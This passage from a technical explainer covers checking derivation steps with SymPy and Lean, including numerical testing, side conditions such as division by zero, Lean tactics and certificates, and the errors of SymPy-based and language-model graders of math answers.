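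Repeating the test with new random values quickly reduces the risk of missing an error. The probability that three independent tests all miss this error is below 3 in 100 million. Drawing from a larger set of values also reduces the risk. For a polynomial of degree 40, a single test that draws from a million whole numbers has at most a 0.004% chance of missing an error.

These figures are the chance that a wrong equality passes the test. The chance that an equality is wrong after passing also depends on how often the writer makes mistakes. The guarantee requires fresh random values for each test. With a fixed list, a wrong equality that holds at every value on the list will pass every time, and anyone who knows the list can construct one.

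The arithmetic also has to be exact. SymPy's integers are exact, but they may become very long. A program can keep them short by working modulo a large prime, but then a nonzero difference between the two expressions becomes zero if all its coefficients are multiples of that prime, as 3a²b + 3ab² does modulo 3.

### Numerical tests for other functions

The lemma covers only polynomials. The function sin(πx) is not zero everywhere, but it is zero at every whole number, so a test that draws whole numbers from 0 to 999 would always wrongly report it as zero. Drawing decimals from an interval avoids this problem, but some different functions agree over a whole interval. For example, √(x²) equals x for every positive x but not for any negative x, so a checker that tried only positive values would never detect the difference.

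Agreement at several well-chosen points is still useful evidence, especially when the likely mistake is a dropped term or a wrong sign. Shalyt and colleagues accepted an answer if SymPy simplified its difference from the reference answer to zero, or if the two agreed to within 0.002% at each of five randomly chosen sets of values. For indefinite integrals, they required the difference to be the same at all five, to allow for the arbitrary constant. The numerical check accepts the correct answers that `simplify` misses, and the team considered it highly unlikely to accept a wrong one.

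A tolerance can still hide a real error. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the expressions 1,000,000 + x and 1,000,000 differ by at most 0.0001%, so a test with a relative tolerance of 0.002% would not detect the loss of x. An absolute tolerance may accept large relative errors when both sides are tiny. Some numbers are too close together for any ordinary tolerance to separate them. For example, e raised to the power π√163 is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, which a computer using the usual sixteen or so digits cannot distinguish from a whole number.

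Rounding can also produce a false counterexample when two expressions are equal. The expressions (1 − cos x)/x² and 2 sin²(x/2)/x² are equal for every nonzero x, and at x = 0.00000001 both are very close to 0.5. But a computer working with sixteen digits rounds cos x to exactly 1, so it evaluates the first expression as 0 and the second as 0.5.

Repeating the calculation with more digits usually shows whether a difference is real or comes from rounding. A real difference would stay about the same size, but with 40 digits both expressions above come out near 0.5. SymPy's `evalf` lets the user choose the number of digits. Interval arithmetic calculates a lower and an upper limit for the result. If both limits for the difference are above zero, or both below, rounding can't explain the difference.

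Testing at the wrong values is a more common source of false counterexamples. Greiner-Petter and colleagues tested the cases that Mathematica could not simplify at ten fixed values, six real and four complex, chosen to avoid 0, ±1 and ±i, where many functions behave badly. Of 3,474 cases, 784 passed at every value tested and 1,784 failed, while many of the others ran out of time. The main causes of failure were missing conditions and the conventions for functions such as the complex logarithm, so the program was often testing a formula at values where it was not claimed to hold.

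They also ran the numerical test on the 1,235 cases that Mathematica had already simplified to zero, and 94 of them failed. In 79 of the failures, Mathematica had returned an indeterminate or infinite result. Most of the other 15 failed because a condition was given in the surrounding text, which the program did not check, and the rest failed because of a bug in Mathematica. None of the 94 was a genuine counterexample.

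Applying conditions too broadly can make a test impossible. The program automatically imported a condition from the library's definition of the gamma function, Γ(z), which requires z to have a positive real part. For Γ(iy) with y real, the real part of the argument is always zero, so the condition excluded every test value. A checker that counted "no failures" as success would therefore have passed any formula in this case.

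A counterexample is therefore reliable only if the values satisfy the step's premises and conditions, both sides have a definite value there, and the difference is too large for rounding to explain. One such counterexample is enough to refute an equality, however many other values agree. The possible outcomes then lead to these verdicts:

| Result of the test | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The difference of two polynomials expands to zero | Pass |
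| The difference of two polynomials expands to something else | Refuted |
| Two polynomials agree at fresh random values | Pass, with a known bound on the risk |
| `simplify` reduces other functions to zero | Pass, where both sides are defined |
| `simplify` does not reach zero, but all test values agree | Inconclusive, with numerical support |
| The sides differ at a reliable test point | Refuted |
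| The translation fails or the computation runs out of time | Inconclusive |

Some checkers count numerical agreement as a pass, which is reasonable if they record it separately from a symbolic pass. Some automatic graders treat a failed simplification as proof that the expressions are not equal, which is much harder to defend.

### False alarms in answer grading

Researchers who test language models on mathematics often use SymPy to compare a model's final answer with a reference answer. Checking whether two lines of a derivation are equal is the same computation, so errors in this grading are also evidence of how step checking can fail.

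*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) grades university competition problems by the simplest rule, counting every inconclusive test as a wrong answer. Its grader strips units and unnecessary words from both answers, translates them with `parse_latex` and simplifies the difference. The test is inconclusive if either answer fails to parse, SymPy raises an error, or five seconds run out. This rule makes grading automatic and repeatable, but a model that writes correct answers in unusual notation will get a lower score. Shalyt and colleagues instead left answers out of their statistics when SymPy could not test them. This avoids false alarms, but the remaining answers may be easier than the ones they removed.

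Snopov and Magai (July 2026), in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, tested fifteen AI systems on 133 research-level problems, with and without access to the computer algebra system Sage. SymPy checked the 3,990 answers and accepted 39.2%. Three language models then reviewed the rejected answers and accepted 747 of them (30.8%) by majority vote. If the reviewers were right, SymPy had rejected almost a third of the correct answers (747 out of about 2,310).

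SymPy's decision matched the final one in 81.3% of cases, but this figure makes SymPy look more reliable than it is. It is high partly because many of the answers were wrong and SymPy was right to reject them. It also counts every acceptance as correct, because the language models reviewed only rejections and would not have caught a wrong answer that SymPy accepted.

Translation probably explains only part of these false alarms. Snopov and Magai chose problems whose answers SymPy could represent, and they told the models to write answers in a form SymPy could read. They attribute most of the recovered answers to equivalent expressions in different forms, which suggests that `simplify` often failed. Their checker had no numerical test, and trying a few values might have identified many of these answers without a language model.

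In other cases, the translation looks like the main problem. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, March 2026) gives three examples of correct answers that a SymPy-based grader rejected. In one, the reference answer was a probability density with the factor 1/(1 + v²), and the model's answer had v² + 1 in the denominator. The paper attributes this to SymPy failing to recognise reordered terms. That can't be the full explanation, because SymPy puts the terms of a sum into a standard order when it builds the expression, so 1 + v² and v² + 1 are identical when typed in directly.

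The two answers also differed in notation. One wrote the base of the exponential as an upright e and the other as an italic e. Both put conditions such as u > 0 after the formula, and the model's answer introduced them with the word "for". Any of these could have caused a parsing error before SymPy did any algebra.

The second example compares −4ni with −4in. The order of the factors doesn't matter here either, but one answer used an upright i and the other an italic i. If the parser took only one of them to be the imaginary unit, SymPy received two different expressions. In the third example, the two answers contained the same infinite product, with n as the index in one and m in the other, and the reference answer began with the words "The generating function is". The words are a problem for the parser, and the renamed index may also cause trouble in the algebra, since it gives SymPy two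 different trees for products that have the same value.

To separate these causes, a person can type both expressions into SymPy by hand, with the intended meaning of each symbol, and repeat the test. If the difference now reduces to zero, the translation was wrong, and a better parser would fix the problem. If it still doesn't, the simplification failed, and a numerical test or an intermediate step may help.

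Aggarwal and colleagues also had people label 168 cases in which math-verify, a widely used grader based on SymPy, disagreed with o3, an OpenAI language model. People agreed with o3 in 158 cases and with math-verify in 10. The published scores imply that math-verify rejected 70 correct answers and accepted 88 wrong ones, so a grader built on SymPy can make both kinds of mistake. This sample doesn't show math-verify's usual error rates, because the researchers left out all the cases where the graders agreed. It also doesn't show which kind of mistake is more common, because they drew equal numbers of disagreements in each direction.

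### Sending rejected answers to language models

Both groups used language models to correct SymPy's mistakes. Aggarwal and colleagues replaced SymPy with o3 for grading, while Snopov and Magai kept SymPy and sent only the answers it rejected to the three models. A language model can ignore a stray phrase, accept both ways of writing i, and treat expressions as equal when they differ only in the name of an index. This seems to remove many false alarms when final answers use varied notation.

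One drawback of using a language model as the judge instead of computer algebra is that its verdict is harder to check. Another program can recompute a zero difference or a counterexample, but it can't verify a language model's verdict in the same way, even when the verdict comes with a short explanation. Shalyt and colleagues avoided language-model judges for a similar reason, citing earlier evidence that they make errors based on superficial patterns.

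Judges can also give contradictory verdicts. When Aggarwal and colleagues used a language model to compare eight answers to the same problem in pairs, it sometimes labeled A equal to B and B equal to C, but A not equal to C, which is impossible for true equality. They looked for such contradictions and regrouped the answers to remove them, but this check isn't possible with a single comparison.

Using several models as judges may not be much safer than using one. The three models that Snopov and Magai used gave unanimous verdicts 97.2% of the time, perhaps because the cases were easy or because the models tend to make the same mistakes. All three were also among the systems under test, so they sometimes judged their own answers. As a safeguard, people inspected 30% of the cases that reached the judges, and their decisions took precedence over the models'. Snopov and Magai still warn against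 relying on small differences between systems, because the judges' verdicts accounted for between 23% and 44% of the answers that each system got credit for.

A grader's mistakes can do more damage when its verdicts are used to train a model. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small model on problems with complicated answers and rewarded it when a grader accepted its answer. The model's average score across their tests rose from 13.3 to 31.8 with a strong language model as the grader, but only to 16.3 with math-verify. The score fell to 9.5 when the grader was a small model specially trained to compare answers, although that grader agreed with people on 83% of the labelled disagreements. Agreement with human labels is therefore a poor guide to how well a grader will work in training.

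When checking derivations, a more basic flaw in sending every rejection to a language model is that the model can overturn correct ones. SymPy rejects nearly every step with a real algebra error, so the model would review nearly all of those steps. If it overlooks a plausible mistake, as language-model critics sometimes do, it will pass a step that SymPy correctly rejected, and catching such mistakes was the reason for using computer algebra. Reviewing rejections can reduce false alarms, but it can't remove any false passes and may add new ones.

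It is safer to run the numerical test before asking a language model, and to let no judge overrule a reliable counterexample. The remaining cases are mainly failed translations and expressions that agree at every test value but do not simplify. A language model can help with these without deciding the result, by proposing another translation, which someone compares with the original line, or an intermediate expression, which SymPy tests against each side. For the sinh example, rewriting the function in terms of w and 1/w would be enough. Shalyt and colleagues describe a similar case, an integral that neither GPT-4o nor the computer algebra systems could solve alone. GPT-4o found a substitution that simplified it, and Mathematica then solved it.

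## Conditions a step depends on: zero denominators, roots and logarithms

Replacing (x² − 1)/(x − 1) with x + 1 requires x ≠ 1. Such a requirement is called a side condition, and writers often leave it out. SymPy and Lean can both accept a step whose side condition is unstated. SymPy treats x as a formal symbol, so x − 1 doesn't count as zero. In Lean, x is a number, but division by zero has a value by convention, so some formulas that ought to fail at zero hold there.

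### Cancellation in SymPy

SymPy automatically turns x/x into 1 and x²/x into x, before any command such as `simplify` runs. It stores a/b as a times b⁻¹ and adds the exponents of equal bases, so x/x becomes x⁰, which is 1.

Dennison (2014), in *Easy/newbie question on default simplification behavior*, noticed that SymPy immediately turned (x + 1)(x − 1)/(x − 1) into x + 1 but left (x² − 1)/(x − 1) as typed. Dennison guessed that this was to preserve the gap at x = 1. Aaron Meurer, SymPy's lead developer, replied that speed was also a reason, since looking for common factors in every new expression could be very slow. Calling `simplify` does cancel the second fraction. Whether a denominator stays visible therefore depends partly on how the expression is written.

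Once the denominator is gone, later commands cannot take it into account. Saraogi (2016) ran into this problem while writing a function that finds where an expression is continuous (*Automatic simplification leads to wrong results in domain determination*). For x/x the answer should exclude 0, but the function receives only the number 1. Similarly, the equation x²/x = 0 has no solution, but SymPy's `solve` receives x = 0 and returns 0. `solve` does better when the denominator remains. In the thread *Rational function factor cancellation in simplify* (EKW, 2017), Meurer pointed out that `solve` finds only the root 0 for (x² + x)/((x − 1)(x + 1)) and correctly leaves out −1.

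Richard Fateman, who has worked on computer algebra for decades, defended the cancellation in both threads that Dennison and EKW started. Fractions of polynomials form an algebraic system called a field of fractions, in which x is an indeterminate and x − 1 is a nonzero element, so cancelling it is always valid. Fateman added that recording every exception would take too much time and memory. This is a fair defence of a general-purpose program, but the letters in a derivation usually stand for numbers, so a checker built on SymPy has to record the exceptions itself.

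Some simplifications are wrong over whole intervals rather than at a single point. In 2017, `simplify` also replaced arcsin(sin x) with x, although arcsin(sin 10) is about −0.575. Meurer agreed that this was more of a problem, because the two expressions are equal only for x between −π/2 and π/2. Current versions make the replacement only if the user sets `inverse=True`.

### Assumptions about symbols

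SymPy's guide to assumptions uses √(x²) as an example. The expression stays as it is for a plain symbol, which may be any complex number, but declaring the symbol real or positive changes the result:

```
from sympy import symbols, sqrt
x = symbols('x')
r = symbols('r', real=True)
p = symbols('p', positive=True)
sqrt(x**2), sqrt(r**2), sqrt(p**2)
# (sqrt(x**2), Abs(r), p)
```

If a derivation replaces √(x²) with x, the step passes the subtract-and-simplify test only under the third declaration. Under either of the others, the difference does not simplify to zero, and x = −1 is a counterexample.

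A declaration about a symbol is therefore a premise and needs the same support as any other. Declaring every symbol positive lets many more simplifications succeed, but if x is a displacement that can be negative, the check can pass a step that is false for negative x.

The default has the opposite weakness when a derivation is about real numbers, because it can leave out a condition that a step needs. SymPy reduces (√x)² to x for a plain symbol, which is right for every complex number. But over the reals, √(x − 3) is undefined when x < 3, so replacing (√(x − 3))² with x − 3 requires x ≥ 3, and SymPy's result doesn't include that condition.

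These declarations describe one symbol at a time, so they cannot express a condition such as x > 3. One workaround is to substitute 3 + t for x, declare t positive and run the test on the new expression.

### Lean's values for undefined expressions

Mathlib, the main library of definitions and proved theorems for Lean, documents most of the relevant conventions. Its *Groups with an adjoined zero element* sets the inverse of 0 to 0 and lists a/0 = 0 as a theorem. Its *Square root of a real number* defines the real square root of a negative number as 0, and its *Real logarithm* gives log 0 the value 0 and makes log(−x) equal to log x. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 1 − 2 = 0. A newcomer questions this convention in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a public record of the Lean community's discussions.

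If 0/0 is defined as 0, then x²/x = x is true for every real x, including x = 0, where both sides are 0. But x/x = 1 is false at x = 0, because the left side is 0. Mathlib has a theorem that a/a = 1 exactly when a ≠ 0.

The tactic `field_simp`, which clears denominators, combines exponents as SymPy does. According to Mathlib's *Lemmas for the field_simp tactic*, it avoids SymPy's shortcut by internally using a special power function in which 0⁰ is 0 instead of 1. The rule for adding exponents then holds even at zero, so x²/x can become x without a condition. The fraction x/x becomes x⁰, which the tactic can replace with 1 only if it can show that x is not zero.

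Lean's developers chose default values for cases like division by zero mainly for convenience. In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input of the declared type. Division could instead take a third input, a proof that the denominator is not zero, and Mathlib has such a version. In Boldt's (2025) thread *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, Jireh Loreaux suggested using this version to write 1/(2/3 + 4/5). Writing even this small number requires proofs that 3, 5 and 2/3 + 4/5 are not zero.

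With default values, writing a formula takes no proof, and the conditions move into the theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard made this point in the Zulip Chat Archive (2020), where the example was that (a/b) × b = a requires b ≠ 0. Other theorems no longer need a condition. Buzzard's standard example, in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), is (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, which also holds at c = 0 because every fraction in it is then 0. FOM's *Adventures in Formalization 4* (2015), a post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, gives a further reason for setting the inverse of 0 to 0, which is that this is the easiest way to keep a useful class of statements about real numbers decidable, meaning that a program can always settle whether they are true.

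The alternatives also have drawbacks. Paulson (2021) considers a three-valued logic in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, where a statement can be undefined as well as true or false. Even x = x would be undefined whenever x is, and mathematicians would have to give up classical logic. But not everyone finds the usual defence convincing. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), James Hanson objected to the suggestion that mathematics has no such thing as "being undefined", because mathematicians use the idea all the time.

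Boldt worried that a long proof might contain a hidden division by zero. Several replies explained that the proofs are still correct, but a statement may not mean what it appears to mean. This can lead a step checker to accept an incorrect step or reject a correct one.

The step "a/b = 0, so a = 0" can cause a false alarm. It is correct in ordinary mathematics, where writing a/b implies that b isn't zero, but it is false in Lean, where 1/0 = 0. Similarly, in Lean, "√x = 0, so x = 0" fails at x = −4, and a − b + b = a fails for natural numbers when a is less than b.

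A proof assistant can give a false pass by accepting a step without a condition that ordinary algebra requires. Mathlib's *A tactic for proving algebraic goals in a field* gives an example in which Lean proves a/(ab) − 1/b = 0 for real a and b, assuming only that a ≠ 0. Lean treats division by zero as 0, so both fractions are 0 when b = 0 and the theorem is still true. Ordinary algebra also requires b ≠ 0, which the proof doesn't mention.

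Default values can also have odd effects in advanced mathematics. The Riemann zeta function is ordinarily undefined at 1, but Hanson noted in Boldt's thread that its value there in Lean is ½(γ − log 4π), where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. If that value had been 0, a natural-looking statement of the Riemann hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real problem. Mathlib's statement explicitly excludes 1, although this is unnecessary because the value is not 0.

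### From T = 1/f to fT = 1

The period T of an oscillation is 1/f, where f is its frequency. Multiplying both sides by f gives fT = 1. The Physics Derivation Graph project checked this step with both tools. Its SymPy function, described earlier, computes one difference for each side. The left difference is Tf − fT, which is zero. The right difference is (1/f) × f − 1, which is also zero because SymPy reduces (1/f) × f to 1 before the function does anything else. The function therefore returns "valid" without checking whether f is zero.

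Lean needs the condition. If f = 0, then 1/f is 0 by convention, so T = 0 satisfies the premise. But fT is then 0, not 1. With the extra hypothesis, the step takes two lines to prove:

```
theorem period_step (T f : ℝ) (hf : f ≠ 0) (h : T = 1 / f) :
    f * T = 1 := by
  rw [h]
  exact mul_one_div_cancel hf
```

The command `rw [h]` replaces T with 1/f. The theorem `mul_one_div_cancel`, from Mathlib's *Lemmas about units in a MonoidWithZero or a GroupWithZero*, then gives f × (1/f) = 1, provided f is not zero. The project considered declaring f and T as positive real numbers, which would rule out zero automatically, but preferred to add the hypothesis that f is not zero because Mathlib has far fewer theorems about positive reals than about reals.

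SymPy's verdict does no harm here, because anyone who writes T = 1/f has already assumed that f isn't zero. The formula has no value otherwise. The hypothesis `hf` restores this assumption, which the written premise implied and Lean's convention removed, so adding it doesn't weaken the step.

In an earlier SymPy session, Physics Derivation Graph (2020) continued from fT = 1 to f = 1/T by dividing both sides by T. This time the premise contains no fraction, so the condition T ≠ 0 needs its own justification. It follows from fT = 1, since fT would be 0 if T were 0. Mathlib has a theorem for this inference, so a checker can prove the condition from the premise without input from the reader.

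### The false proof that 2 = 1

A well-known false proof shows what happens when the premises contradict the condition. Let a and b be equal nonzero numbers.

1. a = b
2. a² = ab
3. a² − b² = ab − b²
4. (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b)
5. a + b = b
6. 2b = b
7. 2 = 1

Line 5 divides both sides of line 4 by a − b, which is zero according to line 1. With a = b = 1, line 4 is 0 = 0 and line 5 is 2 = 1.

If a checker divides both sides by a − b in SymPy, the left side becomes (a − b)(a + b)/(a − b), which SymPy immediately reduces to a + b, and the right side becomes b. Both sides match line 5, so the step passes. SymPy treats a and b as unrelated symbols, so a − b is a nonzero element of the field of fractions. Line 1 makes that treatment wrong, but the computation never uses line 1. If the checker substitutes b for a before dividing, SymPy gets 0/0 and returns `nan`, its marker for an undefined result,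 and the step no longer passes. Solving both equations for a would also expose the error as a lost root, because line 4 has the solutions a = b and a = 0, while line 5 has only a = 0.

Lean allows dividing both sides of line 4 by a − b. The result is 0/0 = 0/0, which is true because 0/0 is 0 in Lean. The proof fails at the next step, reducing (a − b)(a + b)/(a − b) to a + b, because the theorem that cancels the factor requires a − b ≠ 0. In Boldt's thread, Bhavik Mehta observes that the usual proofs of 1 = 0 all fail in Lean this way, because they need a theorem about division that doesn't apply.

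Cancelling the factor without writing a fraction doesn't help either. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), someone wanted to cancel c from ac = 2bc and was surprised to get a result with an "or" in it. Without the assumption c ≠ 0, the equation implies only that a = 2b or c = 0. Line 4 likewise implies only that a + b = b or a − b = 0. Line 1 makes a − b = 0 true, so this result doesn't show whether a + b = b.

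A careless translator can still get the false proof through Lean by adding a − b ≠ 0 to the theorem's hypotheses. This contradicts a = b, and any statement, including line 5, follows from a contradiction. The hypothesis f ≠ 0 in the previous example was safe because f = 2 and T = 1/2 satisfy both it and the premise. Before adding a condition as a hypothesis, it's worth finding a set of values that satisfies it and all the premises.

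### Logarithms and branch cuts

The rule log(xy) = log x + log y holds for positive x and y. It can fail for complex numbers, because a complex number has many logarithms. A logarithm of −1 is any number w with e^w = −1, such as πi, −πi or 3πi. To make the logarithm a function, mathematicians choose one of these, called the principal value. Mathlib's *The complex log function* uses the common choice, in which the imaginary part is greater than −π and at most π, so the principal value of log(−1) is πi.

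The rule log(xy) = log x + log y is false at x = y = −1, where the left side is log 1 = 0 and the right side is πi + πi = 2πi.

The principal value of the logarithm jumps across the negative real axis, which is called a branch cut. Just above −1 the logarithm is close to πi, and just below −1 it is close to −πi. The rule log(xy) = log x + log y fails whenever the imaginary parts of log x and log y add up to a value outside (−π, π], which can happen even if neither x nor y lies on the cut. If x = y = −1 + i, each logarithm has imaginary part 3π/4, so their sum has imaginary part 3π/2. But xy = −2i, and its logarithm has imaginary part −π/2.

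The verdict on a step can depend on what was assumed about its symbols when it was translated. With no assumptions on x and y, SymPy's `logcombine` leaves log x + log y unchanged, and a numerical test at x = y = −1 refutes the rule log x + log y = log(xy). If both symbols are declared positive, `logcombine` returns log(xy). With `force=True`, it combines the logarithms whatever the symbols stand for, so a checker should not use that option.

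In Lean, the rule log(xy) = log x + log y is false for complex numbers, as x = y = −1 shows. For real numbers it is a theorem for all nonzero x and y. It holds even for x = y = −1, because the real log(−1) is 0 by convention. Mathlib's documentation gives this formula as a reason for extending the real logarithm to negative numbers this way. So if a derivation splits the logarithm of a product of two negative numbers, Lean wrongly accepts the step when it is translated into real numbers, but not when it is translated into complex numbers.

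Square roots cause the same problem. Splitting √((−1)(−1)) into √(−1) × √(−1) gives i × i = −1, but the original expression is √1 = 1. Fateman warned in EKW's thread that a system that silently picks one value of such a function mid-computation can be made to prove 0 = 1.

### Finding and proving the conditions

A checker should collect the conditions from the written line, before SymPy has turned it into an expression and possibly cancelled the denominator. It should look at both sides of the step and at the operation between them, since a − b never appears as a denominator in the false proof above. For real numbers, these are the usual conditions:

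| In the written step | Condition |
|---|---|
| A denominator q, a negative power of q, or division of both sides by q | q ≠ 0 |
| An even root of p | p ≥ 0 |
| log p | p > 0 |
| √(p²) becomes p | p ≥ 0 |
| √(pq) becomes √p × √q | p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0 |
| log(pq) becomes log p + log q | p > 0 and q > 0 |
| arcsin(sin p) becomes p | −π/2 ≤ p ≤ π/2 |
| a − b in the natural numbers | a ≥ b |

The conditions in the first three rows ensure that the expressions have values, but a step can still be false when they hold. For example, the left side of √(x² − 6x + 9)/(x − 3) = 1 has a value whenever x ≠ 3, because the expression under the root is (x − 3)², which is never negative. At x = 2, however, the left side is 1/(−1) = −1. The step replaces √((x − 3)²) with x − 3, which is valid only when x ≥ 3. Since the denominator also requires x ≠ 3, the step holds exactly when x > 3.

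The next task is to prove each condition from the premises. If an earlier line established x > 5, then x > 3 follows and the step passes. In Lean, it's best to state the condition as a separate theorem, even when Lean can prove the main equation without it. Otherwise Lean will never check a condition like b ≠ 0 in a/(ab) − 1/b = 0.

Lean can prove many of these conditions automatically. Mathlib's *Discharger for field_simp tactic* lists four methods that `field_simp` uses to try to prove each denominator is nonzero. The tactic looks for the condition among the hypotheses, tries to determine the denominator's sign (x² + 1 is always positive, for example), does the arithmetic if the denominator is a specific number, and finally runs a general simplifier. If all four fail, the denominator may still be nonzero.

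In a February 2025 thread (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Thomas Zhu proposed that `field_simp` should assume denominators are nonzero and leave the unproved cases to the user as extra goals. Zhu had almost never needed the tactic where a denominator could be zero. The same is probably true of most people writing their own proofs, but a derivation that needs checking may contain such a case. The extra goals would be useful there, as long as the checker doesn't count the step as proved until all of them are closed.

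If the premises imply that the condition is false, as a = b does for a − b ≠ 0, the checker should flag the step and, if possible, give values that satisfy the premises but not the conclusion. If the premises neither prove nor disprove the condition, the checker should report it to the reader, for example as "correct if x > 3; no earlier line establishes this". The reader may already know that x is a length greater than 3, or may realize that the step is wrong because x can be 3 or less.

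An accepted condition applies to the rest of the derivation. After y = x²/x is simplified to y = x, no denominator remains, so a later line that sets x = 0 will look valid. The checker should therefore keep x ≠ 0 in the list of premises and test later substitutions against it.

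## Stating a step as a Lean theorem and proving it

A Lean theorem for a step declares the variables and their types, lists the premises as hypotheses and makes the new line the goal. Suppose a derivation contains the lines x + y = 5 and xy = 6 and concludes that x² + y² = 13. In Lean, the step and its proof look like this:

```
theorem sum_of_squares (x y : ℝ) (h₁ : x + y = 5) (h₂ : x * y = 6) :
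    x^2 + y^2 = 13 := by
  linear_combination (x + y + 5) * h₁ - 2 * h₂
```

The names `h₁` and `h₂` stand for the two premises, and the goal follows the colon. A side condition such as x ≠ 0 becomes another hypothesis, provided the earlier lines support it. Other kinds of claim need only small changes:

| Written step | Lean statement |
|---|---|
| (x + 1)² becomes x² + 2x + 1 | `(x : ℝ) : (x + 1)^2 = x^2 + 2*x + 1` |
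| x = 3, so x² = 9 | `(x : ℝ) (h : x = 3) : x^2 = 9` |
| 2x = 6 becomes x = 3, with the same solutions | `(x : ℝ) : 2*x = 6 ↔ x = 3` |
| −2x < 6, so x > −3 | `(x : ℝ) (h : -2*x < 6) : x > -3` |
| The integral of 2x is x² + C | `(x C : ℝ) : HasDerivAt (fun t => t^2 + C) (2*x) x` |

The double arrow means "if and only if", so Lean requires a proof in each direction. Physics Derivation Graph used the double arrow for the oscillation step, in a theorem that for nonzero f, T = 1/f if and only if Tf = 1. The derivation needed only one direction, but the stronger theorem also shows that the step is reversible. The last row states that the function t² + C has derivative 2x at the point x. This form is safer than Lean's `deriv` function, which returns 0 wherever a function has no derivative.

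### The algebra tactics

After stating the theorem, someone has to find a proof. One or two tactics are enough for most algebra steps.

`norm_num` does arithmetic with specific numbers. It can prove that 14.40/0.4 = 36, the calculation behind the shirt price, but it isn't designed for rearranging formulas with variables.

`ring` proves identities such as the expansion of (a + b)³. According to Mathlib's documentation, it puts both sides into a normal form and compares the results. The normal form is much like the output of SymPy's `expand`, but `ring` also builds a proof that each side equals its normal form.

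`ring` treats any expression it can't break down further as an atom, in effect a new variable. It therefore can't prove sin²x + cos²x = 1, because it treats sin x and cos x as two unrelated numbers, whose squares need not add up to 1. It accepts variables in exponents, as in 2 × 2ⁿ × b = b × 2ⁿ⁺¹, but doesn't yet have a rule that turns 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ into 4ⁿ. It proves a − a = 0 but not a/a = 1, which is false in Lean at a = 0. It also doesn't use hypotheses such as x + y = 5.

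Proving a step with fractions usually takes two tactics. `field_simp` puts everything over a common denominator and cross-multiplies, and `ring` proves the equation that remains. If x ≠ 0 is a hypothesis, `field_simp` turns (x + 1/x)² + (x + 1/x) = 1 into (x² + 1)(x² + 1 + x) = x². According to the Mathlib documentation, `field_simp` skips any denominator it can't prove is nonzero. The tutorial *Combining tactics* demonstrates this with the step from b = a² + 3a to b/a − a = 3. If the reader deletes the hypothesis a ≠ 0, `field_simp` does nothing useful.

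The newer tactic `field` runs both stages at once, but it can fail on a correct step for trivial reasons. Mathlib's example is a/(a + b) + b/(b + a) = 1, with the hypothesis b + a ≠ 0. `field` can't prove this until another tactic has put the sums in the same order.

For inequalities, `linarith` assumes the opposite of the goal and looks for a contradiction. To prove that −2x < 6 implies x > −3, it assumes x ≤ −3 and moves everything to the left, which gives two inequalities:

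- −2x − 6 < 0
- x + 3 ≤ 0

Multiplying the lower one by 2 and adding it to the upper one gives 0 < 0, which is impossible. An untrusted part of the tactic finds the multipliers, by default with the simplex algorithm, a standard method of linear programming. `linarith` then uses `ring` to prove that the variables cancel. To prove an equation such as a = 3, `linarith` proves a ≤ 3 and a ≥ 3 separately.

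According to Mathlib's documentation, `linarith` succeeds on real or rational numbers exactly when the linear inequalities contradict each other. On whole numbers, it can miss a contradiction. For example, no whole number satisfies 2x = 1, but x = 1/2 does, so adding multiples of the equation never produces a contradiction.

`linarith` also treats a product such as xy as an atom, so it can't prove that x > 2 and y > 3 imply xy > 6. `nlinarith` extends it by first multiplying the hypotheses in pairs. Here it adds (x − 2)(y − 3) > 0, which expands to xy > 3x + 2y − 6. Since 3x and 2y are both greater than 6, the right side is greater than 6, and `linarith` can finish the proof. `nlinarith` also adds the fact that each square appearing in the step is nonnegative, but it doesn't do this for other squares. For example, the user usually has to supply (a − b)² ≥ 0 to prove a² + b² ≥ 2ab.

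### A certificate worked in full

The equation x² + y² = 13 follows from two others, and `linear_combination` is made for such steps. The user gives a coefficient for each premise, and the tactic checks that multiplying the premises by these coefficients and adding the results gives the goal.

Moving everything to the left turns the premises into x + y − 5 = 0 and xy − 6 = 0, and the goal into x² + y² − 13 = 0. The coefficients in the proof above are x + y + 5 and −2, so the tactic has to check this identity:

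x² + y² − 13 = (x + y + 5)(x + y − 5) − 2(xy − 6)

The product (x + y + 5)(x + y − 5) on the right side is (x + y)² − 25, which expands to x² + 2xy + y² − 25. Subtracting 2xy − 12 leaves x² + y² − 13, so the identity holds for all x and y. When the premises are true, x + y − 5 and xy − 6 are both zero, so the right side is zero and the left side is too.

The identity is the certificate, and `ring` can prove it without using either premise. An older page of the mathlib documentation calls `linear_combination` "a certificate checker". The tutorial *Basics of polyrith* notes that `ring` is effectively `linear_combination` with no premises. The method also works for complex numbers, where `linarith` can't run directly because complex numbers have no order.

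Bad coefficients can't make Lean accept a false step, because the identity would fail and Lean would report an error. If the writer had concluded x² + y² = 12 instead, no coefficients would work. Both premises hold at x = 2 and y = 3, so every combination of them is zero there, but x² + y² − 12 is 1.

A certificate also shows which premises the proof used. If a premise has coefficient zero, the conclusion follows without it, which may mean the writer reached the line some other way.

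### Finding with one program and checking with another

John Harrison and Laurent Théry developed this division of labour in the early 1990s, when they linked the proof assistant HOL to Maple. They described the system briefly in *Reasoning About the Reals* (1993) and fully in *A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple* (1998). In the later paper, they separate finding a solution from checking it, and relate this separation to the complexity class NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find.

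*Theorem Provers and Computer Algebra Systems* (Harrison, 1994), a set of talk slides, lists three ways HOL could treat an answer from Maple. HOL could trust the answer completely, accept it but label the resulting theorem, or not trust it at all and check it. Checking is easy when the answer is a factorization, an integral or a solution to an equation.

Harrison's example was the integral of sin³u from 0 to t, which Maple gave as −⅓ sin²t cos t − ⅔ cos t + ⅔. HOL could differentiate this, but neither program simplified the derivative to sin³t. So Harrison replaced sin t with x and cos t with y, subtracted x³ from the derivative and used Maple to factor the result. Maple returned −⅔x(x² + y² − 1), which HOL could easily check by multiplying out. Since sin²t + cos²t = 1, the last factor is zero, so Maple's integral was right.

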